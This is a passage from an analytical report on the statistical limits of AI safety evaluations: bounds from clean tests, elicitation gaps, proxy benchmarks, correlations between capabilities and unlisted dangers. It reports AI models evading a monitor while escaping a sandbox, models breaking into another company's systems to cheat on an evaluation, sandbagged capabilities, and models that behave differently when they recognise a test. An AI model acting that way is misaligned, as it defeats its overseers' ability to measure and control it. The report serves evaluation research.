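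*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a related method, which adjusts a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version and uses that version to estimate how often the original misbehaves. This requires access to the model's weights.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses small tests to forecast which behaviours would appear with up to a thousand times as many queries. Each query has some probability of eliciting the behaviour, and the highest probabilities in a sample rise predictably as the sample grows. The method extrapolates this rise to larger numbers of queries.

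These methods could get around Kaur's second theorem, which covers only the counting of harmful outputs in roughly independent trials. But the tester has to assume that a trend measured where failures are common continues to where they are rare. That is plausible for a behaviour that gradually becomes rarer, but there may be no trend to measure if the behaviour needs a trigger that none of the test prompts contains.

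### From test prompts to real use

All the limits so far apply to prompts like those in the test. Kaur argues that they imply nothing about other prompts. Suppose the model gives harmful outputs only for one kind of request, which is very rare in the test but makes up almost all of real use. The test will probably be clean, but nearly every user will get harmful outputs.

To apply a test's limit to real use, the tester has to assume something about how prompts in use differ from those in the test. Suppose no kind of request is more than ten times as common in use as in the test. The harm rate in use can then be at most ten times the rate on the test, so 520 clean prompts would limit it to 5.7%. Without a maximum ratio like this, the test can't limit the harm rate in use to anything below 100%.

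In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how severe this problem can be. One example is a self-driving car whose test drives seldom include snow and whose owner lives where it always snows. Suppose it snows on 1 in 10,000 test drives, and one car always fails in snow while another never does. After 520 test drives, there is a 95% chance that neither car has encountered snow. Any estimate of the car's failure rate for this owner must then be wrong by at least 0.24 on average across the two cars, on a scale from 0 to 1.

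A tester who thinks of snow can drive in it. Srivastava's limit for testers who choose each query based on earlier answers is far weaker, because it uses triggers that are as rare in use as in testing. To hide a common trigger from such a tester, Srivastava must assume that someone in the real world holds a cryptographic key that the tester lacks. The larger error therefore applies to testers who sample passively and don't know which conditions they are missing.

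There is some evidence that benchmarks differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But people who want to cause harm don't write ordinary queries, and an adversarial benchmark may resemble their requests closely. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

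Carmakers can avoid much of the problem by testing on real roads, but this requires driving long distances. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from an international standard, in which an automatic braking system must not brake by mistake more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If those collisions happen once every B kilometres on average, the rule of three requires about 3B kilometres without the system braking by mistake. For cars with more automation, the same method gives distances too long to drive. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the distance and found none that could fully replace road testing.

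## Why do AI evaluations detect some dangers better than others?

Like Sweden's search for tapeworms in pigs, a capability evaluation detects a hazard only if several steps go right. The tasks have to cover the dangerous capability, the model has to attempt them, it needs enough tools and time to succeed, and the scorer has to recognise the success. Running more prompts doesn't help if the prompts test something other than the danger, or if the model refuses most of them or lacks the tools it needs.

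If each of these four steps has a 90% chance of going right, given that the earlier ones did, the test's sensitivity is 0.9⁴, or 0.66. If the chance for one step drops to 50%, the sensitivity drops to 0.36. With a prior of 20% and no false alarms, the probability that the model has the capability after a negative result is then 13.7% instead of 7.9%. The steps fail at different rates in different categories of danger, so a laboratory can run a sensitive test for one category and a test that detects almost nothing for another without noticing.

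### Weak elicitation

Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, observed in 2024 that models that fail a task without tools or supporting software often succeed when testers provide them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published evaluations in five applied fields, calls this the elicitation gap. It concludes that if a claim about what a model can do doesn't explain how testers elicited that ability, it is a claim about only one test configuration.

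The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 leading AI systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In its summary of the findings, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the trade association techUK names scaffolding as a key factor in what the systems achieve. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work through many steps.

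The number of attempts a model gets also affects whether an evaluation detects a danger. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection tested 13 models on a hard DNA-design task with ten target sequences. A jury of three other models scored each design from 0 to 1. Reflection's own model, Beam, averaged 27.9% and ranked eleventh. Taking the best of up to three attempts at each sequence raised its score to 51.6% and its rank to fifth. If a tester had set the threshold for concern at 50%, Beam's average score would have fallen below it and its best-of-three score above it. The best-of-three score is the better guide to what a patient attacker could get, provided that the attacker can tell a good design from a bad one.

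The scoring also limited what this task could detect. Beam often submitted a kind of design that the scoring guide did not cover, and these designs received little or no credit. Nobody made the DNA to test whether any of them would have worked.

Some elicitation failures are simple formatting problems. Three of Reflection's biology tests used an answer format with a dollar sign in the placeholder. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the scoring program treated their clear answers as missing. Reflection noticed and removed the sign before scoring. Otherwise the scores would have understated those models' knowledge of virology.

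### Refusals scored as inability

On the same three tests, Reflection counted refusals as wrong answers. On another test, World-Class Biology, it counted refusals separately. Beam answered 37.9% of all the questions correctly, or 39.8% of those it didn't refuse. The difference is small because Beam refused only 4.9% of the questions.

That test covers advanced research problems, not weapons. When Reflection gave Beam 398 high-risk biological requests that a model should refuse, Beam refused 64.6% of them. Refusals can therefore reduce a test's sensitivity much more when its questions are close to the real danger than when they are harmless substitutes. This doesn't always happen, since Beam never refused the hard DNA-design task, which also had obvious potential for misuse.

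The refusal rate was much higher in an experiment in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI tested whether models could get out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can do, without setting off a monitor. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it made in the weakest sandbox, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused in 64% of its runs, even though AISI was testing a version with its safeguards switched off. Counting those refusals as failures would have reduced its success rate to about 16% and hidden almost all of a large increase in ability.

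*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological dangers. It separately measured each model's knowledge, how well the service resisted attempts at misuse, and how usable any harmful answers were. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance. The correlations between the three measures were weak to moderate, from 0.33 to 0.56, so a tester could not have used one to predict another with much confidence.

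Some of the resistance came from filters that the provider runs outside the model. At the most heavily filtered service, 78.6% of replies came back empty, without an explicit refusal. A tester who marked those replies as wrong answers would mostly have measured the effect of the filter.

Counting refusals as failures is reasonable when testing whether an ordinary user can get dangerous help from the service as it stands, but it is a mistake when testing what the model can do. The difference is especially important for a model like Beam, because anyone can download it and train it further.

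### Proxy tasks that leave out steps

Evaluators cannot let a volunteer build a biological weapon to test whether an AI model helps, so they use proxies. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. Automatically graded question-and-answer benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

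The three most common benchmarks, all public, differ in how closely they resemble laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in experiments, with questions meant to be impossible to answer by searching the internet. LAB-Bench covers general biological research. In one part, the model must find errors planted in published laboratory protocols, though an attacker could look up the correct version. The questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy often resemble those in a science quiz. Ho and Berg consider the virology test much more informative than the other two.

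They think a low score on such benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they call a high score "highly ambiguous". This reasoning, like Google DeepMind's about multiple-choice scores, depends on nearly every dangerous model scoring high. That assumption is weakened because knowledgeable models can score low when they refuse to answer or make formatting errors.

Most of what the benchmarks omit is physical. Sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons stress hands-on skill, which people acquire by doing experiments, and access to well-equipped laboratories. If these are the real obstacles, a model can do well on every written test without making anyone more dangerous, so benchmarks that omit them produce false alarms rather than missed dangers.

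Two human studies suggest how large the gap can be. In an uplift study, experts compare the work of people who had a model's help with the work of people who didn't. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes one in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with the model would have. But when 153 people did multistage work in a laboratory, access to AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they finished.

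The written study may have exaggerated the danger, or the laboratory trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Ho and Berg warn that even laboratory trials can overstate the benefit by providing equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain, or understate it because participants have less time and determination than an attacker would.

An evaluation is less sensitive when it omits a step where the model would help. Of the 279 questions in the current virology test, 172 require images, and Reflection used only the other 107. Unusual skill at diagnosing a failed experiment from a photograph would not have raised a model's score on those 107 questions.

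Benchmarks also stop being useful when every model does well on them. By June 2025, most public biology benchmarks were close to saturated, though the virology test was an exception. In November 2026, Beam scored 52% on the virology test's text questions, while human experts scored 21.1%. On a related test about human pathogens, all 13 models in Reflection's comparison scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with an expert reference of 31%. If scoring above the experts counts as an alarm, every model sets it off, and the test can no longer give a negative result.

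### Tasks that end too soon

Time limits can make a slow success look like a failure, and the effect on the score depends on how unfinished attempts are counted. Reflection stopped each attempt at its DNA-design tasks after 2.5 hours, or after 800 or 1,000 messages. On an easier design task, two of Beam's 30 attempts ran out of time after it repeatedly used its tools incorrectly, and Reflection excluded them. Beam succeeded in 23 of the other 28, or 82.1%. Counting the two as failures would have lowered its success rate to 76.7%. On three of the knowledge tests, by contrast, answers that were cut off got no credit.

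Time limits weaken tests most when the real danger takes days or weeks to unfold, because the tester can observe only parts of it. CSIS, citing AISI, reports that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. Tasks that were long enough to be realistic for last year's models may therefore be too short for this year's.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that chemical and biological testing generally examines one AI tool at a time, although real work might combine several. The report concludes that it is unclear whether current evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

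Testing a chatbot by itself would not reveal what an expert could achieve by combining it with specialised AI models, such as models of genomes. CSIS describes a study from August 2026 in which researchers used genome models to design thousands of candidate viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised nearly 300 of them and found that 16 were viable. This took expert researchers, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening, so it is weak evidence of what a novice could do.

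### How the categories compare

Cyber evaluations have the clearest success criterion. Evaluators can see whether the model reaches its target in a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, so they don't have to guess whether a written plan would have worked. The test is also close to the real activity, because cyberattacks take place on computers.

A clear criterion for success can still miss a lot about what a model can do. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 newer security challenges from start to finish, but a model that failed each one at the last step would get the same score as one that failed at the first. A model can also get the right answer in the wrong way. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that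 helped them cheat. Their scores no longer fairly measured their ability to do the tasks, though the break-in was itself strong evidence of cyber skill.

Biology has many more indirect measures than chemistry, and the International AI Safety Report says that chemical risk evaluations have received less attention than biological ones. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has a joint chemical and biological section, but its tests focus on biological agents and, as Meta acknowledges, don't cover every capability that could help an attacker. Reflection tested Beam's biological abilities with knowledge questions, design tasks and human participants, but tested its chemical abilities with knowledge questions only. A developer who reports one negative result for "chemical and biological" risk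 may therefore have tested for biological risk much better than for chemical risk.

One study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), did give the domains roughly equal attention. Researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights used one protocol to test an unreleased model in all four CBRN domains. Over 500 people with little training in the relevant science wrote attack plans for fictional scenarios. One group used only an internet search engine, another had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then revised with it. Experts scored all the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

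An improvement on some measure counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. It also had to appear both when people planned from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise. Only the radiological domain showed material uplift.

| Domain | Plans made with the model | Rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No |
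| Biological | 94 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No |

The experts rated the model's instructions about as highly in chemistry as in radiology, but the plans improved enough to meet the threshold only in radiology. The internet may already provide what people need for the chemical scenario, or the study may have missed a real improvement. If the model's true benefit on some measure is exactly 10% of the scale, the measured benefit will fall below 10% by chance about half the time. Both comparisons have to meet the threshold, so the study would detect the benefit on that measure at most about half the time, and about a quarter of the time if the comparisons were independent. The rule makes false alarms unlikely, but it also makes the study more likely to miss benefits close to the threshold.

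The radiological domain had the smallest groups but still produced a positive result, so sample size doesn't explain why the other three came out negative. The scenarios might, because each domain had only one. The nuclear scenario was about acquiring and smuggling material, so its negative result is evidence about help with those tasks but not with designing a weapon. The study also left out people with substantial expertise, although experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people with such expertise.

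Gupta and colleagues' study was unusually large. They describe an earlier trial by RAND, another research institute, which had only 15 teams and found no significant difference in the viability of biological attack plans. A trial that small could detect only a very large effect. In Reflection's own trial, ten participants used Beam and ten used another AI model, Kimi K3. That design could show whether Beam was more helpful than Kimi K3, but it would have found no difference if both models had been equally dangerous.

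Tests of persuasion have neither a clear criterion nor a realistic setting. CSIS points out that AI can generate propaganda at scale, but political influence also requires an audience and access to platforms. An experiment can measure whether a conversation changes a participant's mind, but it can't easily reproduce months of contact with someone the participant trusts. It may therefore miss a model whose influence builds slowly. It may also raise a false alarm about a model that persuades people in a study but would never reach them outside it.

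AI research ability has some of the same testing advantages as cyber ability, because a computer can check whether a program runs faster or a trained model scores higher. But choosing a good research question and pursuing it for weeks is harder to score, and a test that lasts a few hours samples only the short parts of the job. The alarm threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the company's threshold for the automation of AI research, so a negative result from before the change may not mean the same as one from after it.

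### Looking for a capability that is known to be there

Positive controls measure sensitivity more directly. Researchers have made them by training models to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. Evaluators without the password then try to recover the skill.

In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues compared several ways to recover a model's hidden skills. Prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples) could recover them, but activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs, failed. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) revisited this comparison with eleven locked models and found that a different form of activation steering worked as well as fine-tuning.

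The model had the capability throughout, so the earlier tests missed it. A negative result from the original form of steering would have been almost no evidence that the capability was absent. Fine-tuning is more sensitive but harder to use, since it requires correct examples and the ability to change the model. An outside tester who can only send prompts can't use steering or fine-tuning, and so can establish only a lower limit on what the model can do.

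These controls measure how well evaluators recover a skill that training has locked away, but not whether an evaluation would detect a skill that appears only with better tools or more time. The controls also have to match the category of danger being tested. AuditBench gives separate detection rates for 14 hidden behaviours, but those are habits such as deferring to users, not dangerous skills.

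Re-testing a model with more effort gives a rougher estimate of a test's sensitivity. On Reflection's easier design task, Beam solved all ten targets at least once in three tries, so all ten were within its ability. Each completed attempt had succeeded 82% of the time. A test that allowed only one attempt per target would therefore have a sensitivity of 82% to Beam's ability on a typical target. Estimates like this tend to be too high when the second test is also imperfect, because they leave out capabilities that both tests miss.

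### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. This matters most when the test measures a propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, a test of whether a model cheats when nobody is checking works only if the model acts as it would outside the test. A model that knows it is being tested can still show its full ability on a biology problem, unless it deliberately underperforms. One possible error listed in Anthropic's Risk Report is that covert capabilities are stronger than the company believes.

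AI models now commonly recognize that they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to figures AISI published in December 2026. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found the same ability in several Chinese models and gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for it.

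A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a real choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a reader can't adjust an estimate of the audit's sensitivity without knowing the size and direction of the effect.

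*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), another LessWrong post, measures the effect directly in a small experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment used a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

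If these results hold, recognition would greatly reduce this test's sensitivity. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, a tester would need eight runs at the rate without the extra line and 42 at the rate with it. If the tester initially put the probability that the model had the propensity at 20%, five clean runs would lower it to 3.0% at the first rate, but only to 14.8% at the second.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six handled them worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was testing changed its success rate substantially, in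 one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

The two results may be compatible, because the line in the Fable experiment also hinted at what the benchmark was measuring, and Hsu and Arnesen found that this is the part that matters. In their evaluations, models that misunderstood the objective looked less safe than they were, which causes false alarms, whereas an accurate hint made a model look safer in the Fable experiment. Recognizing the evaluation had much less visible effect on skill in Reflection's easier DNA-design task. Of the three models with perfect scores, one hardly mentioned grading, another often speculated about it, and the third searched its environment for information about the evaluation.

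## When does a negative result in one capability category bear on another?

A laboratory that tests a model's cyber skills well and its chemical skills badly may hope that a negative cyber result also counts against chemical danger. Whether it does depends on how often the two capabilities occur together. Suppose a test reacts only to capability A, with sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, and let C be a capability in another category. The chance of an alarm then differs between models with and without C by

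P(alarm | C) − P(alarm | no C) = (s − f) × [P(A | C) − P(A | no C)]

A negative result for capability A lowers the probability of capability C only if the two tend to occur together, either because something else produces both or because C requires A. If models with C have A less often than other models do, as when the two are mutually exclusive, a negative result for A makes C more probable. The result doesn't change the probability of C if the two capabilities are independent or if the test reveals nothing about A.

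### A shared cause

Suppose a new model has a 30% chance of high general ability, G. A model with G has capability A with probability 0.8 and, independently, capability C with probability 0.4. A model without G has neither. The test for A has a sensitivity of 0.9 and never raises false alarms.

Of 1,000 such models, 300 have G, 240 have A and 120 have C. The test raises an alarm for 216 models, which leaves 784. Only 84 of these have G, and 40% of the 84, or about 34, have C. A negative result for A therefore lowers the probability of C from 12% to 4.3%, although none of the tasks involved C. The test for A also works as a test for C, with a sensitivity of 0.72 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.15.

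Better testing of A can't lower the probability of C much further. A perfect test for A would leave 760 models without A, of which 60 have G and 24 (3.2%) have C.

The inference works by making G less probable, so it weakens if the tester already has good evidence of G:

| Probability of G before the test | C before | C after a negative result for A |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 36% | 28.6% |
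| 99% | 39.6% | 38.6% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% |

Developers usually know a lot about a model's general ability before they test it for dangers. For a leading model that has already done well on ordinary benchmarks, the last rows are the realistic ones. The shared cause is most useful for clearing small or weak models, which probably lack G.

A negative result from a very capable model can also be evidence that the test is blind. Suppose G is certain and there is a 20% chance that the test for A is blind. A working test would give a negative result 28% of the time and a blind test would always give one, so a negative result raises the probability of blindness from 20% to 47%. If the same fault could affect the test for C, for example because the model refuses both kinds of task, the tester should also place less trust in a negative result for C.

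### How strongly do abilities go together?

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in their scores. In an earlier study reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a single factor explained 65.6%.

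Dangerous knowledge seems to follow the same pattern. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' general capability with their scores on the biology questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, with the scores reversed so that a higher one meant the model had less dangerous knowledge. The correlation was −0.875, so more capable models tended to have more of this knowledge.

Even when scores in two capability categories have a correlation of 0.7, ruling out danger in one can leave more than half the original probability of danger in the other. Suppose that a model counts as dangerous in a category if it is in the top tenth of models there, and that scores in the two categories follow a joint normal distribution. If a perfect test rules out danger in one category, the probability of danger in the other falls from 10% to about 6%. With a correlation of 0.9, it would fall to about 3.5%.

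Published correlations also overstate the link for models of similar age. Epoch AI notes that benchmark scores correlate strongly across many years of releases because a model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 on almost anything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separated models by period. On four benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. These samples are tiny, and with four models the largest component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated. In the same data, scores on a coding benchmark and a test of difficult general knowledge had a correlation of 0.04.

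A tester of a leading model needs to know whether abilities still go together among models of equal general ability. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest component of the data, a general capability score, explained about half the variance. The second was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. This second component separated models that were good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end, hence the name "Claudiness". Considering this component alone, a low mathematics score would make strong agentic skills slightly *more* likely, so a negative result in one category could raise the probability of danger in another.

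According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models in most generations have done better on software engineering than their general scores would predict. They have done worse in mathematics, but that gap may be narrowing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within one point of their general scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one number predicts most benchmark scores well, but that the ranking of two models can reverse between domains.

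Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but inferring danger in one category from scores in another would be less reliable in the contingent world. There, a developer could train a model heavily on biology and nothing else, and its failure at cyber tasks would be almost no evidence about its biological abilities. Epoch AI takes the Claude profile as slight evidence for the contingent world.

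A jump in cyber skill during 2026 fits either explanation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into an index and put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. AISI thought this was probably a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured performance*. If so, cyber skill rose along with general ability, but a tester who assumed the usual pace of progress would still have underestimated it.

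### When one capability requires another

A prerequisite is a stronger link than a shared cause. If C requires A, every model with C also has A, so C cannot be more probable than A. If the earlier example still has 240 models with A and 120 with C, but all 120 are among the 240, the test for A misses only 12 of the 120. A negative result then lowers the probability of C to 1.5%, because 12 of the 784 models that test negative have C. A negative result from a perfect test for A would rule out C.

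That conclusion fails if a model can do C without A. If 12 of the 120 models with C lack A, the probability of C after a negative result is 2.9%, nearly twice what it is when C requires A. If 24 lack A, it is 4.3%, the same as in the shared-cause example, because a fifth of the models with C lacked A there too.

A cyberattacker can easily find another route when one model lacks a capability the attack needs. Epoch AI points out that an attacker has to find a weakness in software and then develop an exploit, the code or input that takes advantage of it. A model that can't develop exploits can't complete such an attack alone, but someone else can supply the missing step. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. An attacker could therefore find a weakness with one model and exploit it with another,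 so a negative result for either model alone would rule out less than it seems to.

The test must also check for A at the level that C needs. A Mythos Preview scan of curl, a heavily audited code library, turned up one real weakness of low severity and four false positives, according to curl's maintainers. A tester who used curl alone to judge whether the model could find weaknesses might have called the result negative. Yet at 21 organisations, including some that used the model, the number of serious weaknesses recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI cautions that a surge in spending on the search may explain much of that rise. But finding little in heavily audited code doesn't show that a model can't find weaknesses in ordinary software.

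*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that several moderate abilities may support effective action when combined in a suitable workflow, so assessors should examine how they interact. If a laboratory sets each category's threshold at the level where that ability would be dangerous alone, a model could be below every threshold and still be dangerous, so the laboratory also needs to test the abilities in combination.

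Evidence from training suggests that prerequisites are a useful but imperfect guide. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked when models learned simple tasks, such as changing letters to upper case or translating, and tasks that combine them. Of 76 combined tasks, 54 emerged no earlier than their components, and the other 22 (29%) did not follow that order. If 29% of the models with C lacked A, a negative result for A would leave the probability of C at 5.5%. However, the order in which a model learns tasks is only loosely related to the share of models with C that lack A.

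Having every component skill doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) found that models could be proficient at two skills separately, and carry them out accurately one after the other, yet fail when they had to use both in a single call. A reliable negative result for one prerequisite of a capability is therefore stronger evidence against that capability than positive results for all its prerequisites are for it.

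Testers can decide in advance when a negative result for one capability will count as evidence about another. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) recommends drawing a graph of the relevant capabilities, with arrows for dependencies, and then choosing tasks that measure those capabilities. People can then dispute any of the claimed dependencies before the results are in.

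Developers also use prerequisites as early warnings about models they haven't built yet. They test for a "precursor" capability (A) that should appear before the dangerous one (C), and continue development if A is absent. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, object that nobody can predict how large the gap between the two will be, or whether there will be one. A third factor might produce both at once. A negative result for A can then be good evidence that the tested model lacks C, even though A is a poor warning sign of C in its successor.

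### How probable is at least one danger?

After working out the probability of each dangerous capability, a developer still has to decide about the whole model. The probability that it has at least one can't be greater than the sum of the separate probabilities. This is the union bound, and it holds however the capabilities are related. Ten capabilities at 5% each give at most 50%. The actual figure depends on how they occur together:

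| Relation between the ten capabilities | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two ever occur together | 50% |
| Independent | 40% |
| Shared cause: G has probability 10%, and each capability has probability 0.5 given G | 10% |
| All present or all absent | 5% |

The expected number of dangerous capabilities is 0.5 in every row. A shared cause makes a model less likely to have any of them, but a model that has one will probably have several. If the harms add up, expected harm is the same in all four rows.

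The union bound is demanding when the list of capabilities is long. *PropensityBench* (2025) defines 30 dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, self-proliferation, biosecurity and chemical security. To use the union bound to show that the probability of a model having at least one of them is below 5%, a developer would need to get the average probability per capability below about 0.17%. Assuming independence would barely relax this requirement, because the sum is close to the exact probability when the individual probabilities are this small.

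### Corrections for testing many capabilities

Testers who use error rates instead of probabilities of danger face a related problem, because the chance of wrongly clearing at least one capability grows with the number they test. In the one-sided test that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose, a tester declares a capability absent at a 1% threshold after 299 clean trials, with a 5% risk of error. If a model has ten capabilities at exactly that threshold and the tests are independent, the tester has about a 40% chance of wrongly declaring at least one of them absent.

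Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections for testing m capabilities at once, both based on p-values. The p-value of a clean run is the chance of getting no successes if the true rate were exactly at the threshold, and it is 4.95% for 299 clean trials. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error, here 5%, by m. With ten capabilities, each p-value must be at most 0.5%, which takes 528 clean trials per capability instead of 299. The chance of wrongly clearing any of them is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

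The Simes correction is less strict than Bonferroni's. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the j-th of m with j × 5%/m. With ten capabilities the limits are 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and so on up to 5%, and the results pass if any p-value is within its limit. Ten clean runs of 299 trials each satisfy the last limit, although they all fail Bonferroni's. But passing the Simes test shows only that at least one of the ten capabilities is below the threshold. To show that a particular capability is below it, the tester needs a stepwise procedure built on the test. Unlike Bonferroni's limits, Simes's also require the tests to be independent or to depend on one another in certain ways.

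Whether a tester needs to correct for running multiple tests depends on the claim. A tester who issues a single all-clear only if all ten tests separately meet the 5% standard needs no correction. If any capability is at or above its threshold, a false all-clear requires that capability's own test to miss it, which happens at most 5% of the time. A tester who publishes a list of cleared capabilities does need a correction, because each entry is another chance to be wrong.

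### Categories nobody listed

All these calculations start from a list of dangers. Statisticians can estimate how much a list leaves out from how often new kinds of thing still turn up. The chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen is called the missing mass. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the standard estimate, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, which is the share of observations whose kind has occurred exactly once.

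If a company records 1,000 independent attempts to misuse its model, and 30 of them are each the only example of their kind, the estimated chance that the next attempt will be of a new kind is 3%. With 95% confidence, the error in this estimate is guaranteed only to be at most 16 percentage points, so the true chance could be as high as 19%. Guaranteeing an error of at most one point would take about 260,000 attempts. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to conditions that a machine-learning system has encountered, but too rarely to handle reliably.

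A missing mass of 3% could consist of thousands of very rare kinds or of one fairly common kind. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, put a limit on the most common kind that remains unseen. In their model, each sampling unit, such as a patient, may show any number of categories, and each category has a fixed probability of appearing. If there are M possible categories and n units, then with confidence 1 − α every unseen category has a probability of at most about

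ln(M/α)/n

This is the rule of three with a Bonferroni correction. For 520 units and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.6% for one category, 1.0% for ten and 1.9% for a thousand. The limit grows so slowly with the number of categories that a tester needs only a rough estimate of how many there could be.

If there could be any number of categories, no limit based only on n and α is valid, because there could always be so many rare categories that some of the less rare ones go unseen by chance. Colombi and colleagues solve this by estimating the average number of categories per unit from the data and using it to set the limit. If that average were known to be one, a sample of a thousand units would limit the frequency of every unseen category to about 0.8%. Although new mutations keep turning up in tumours at an almost constant rate, their method gave a limit close to 1% for any single unseen mutation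 in breast cancer.

The method works for tumours because patients are roughly independent and a mutation's frequency doesn't change while researchers collect samples. Dangers from AI models don't meet those conditions. Successive models share training data and methods, so twenty safe models are not twenty independent observations. A capability that no model could have had last year may be in every leading model next year, so its probability isn't constant. Attackers copy whatever works, so a rare kind of misuse becomes common as soon as someone publishes it. Testers may also see an unfamiliar danger and not recognise it, whereas a mutation is in a patient's DNA whether or not anyone suspected it.

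In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) expect AI to make unlisted dangers harder to foresee, because models learn from different material than people do. For example, a language model also trained on genomes might identify a biological threat that human experts had missed.

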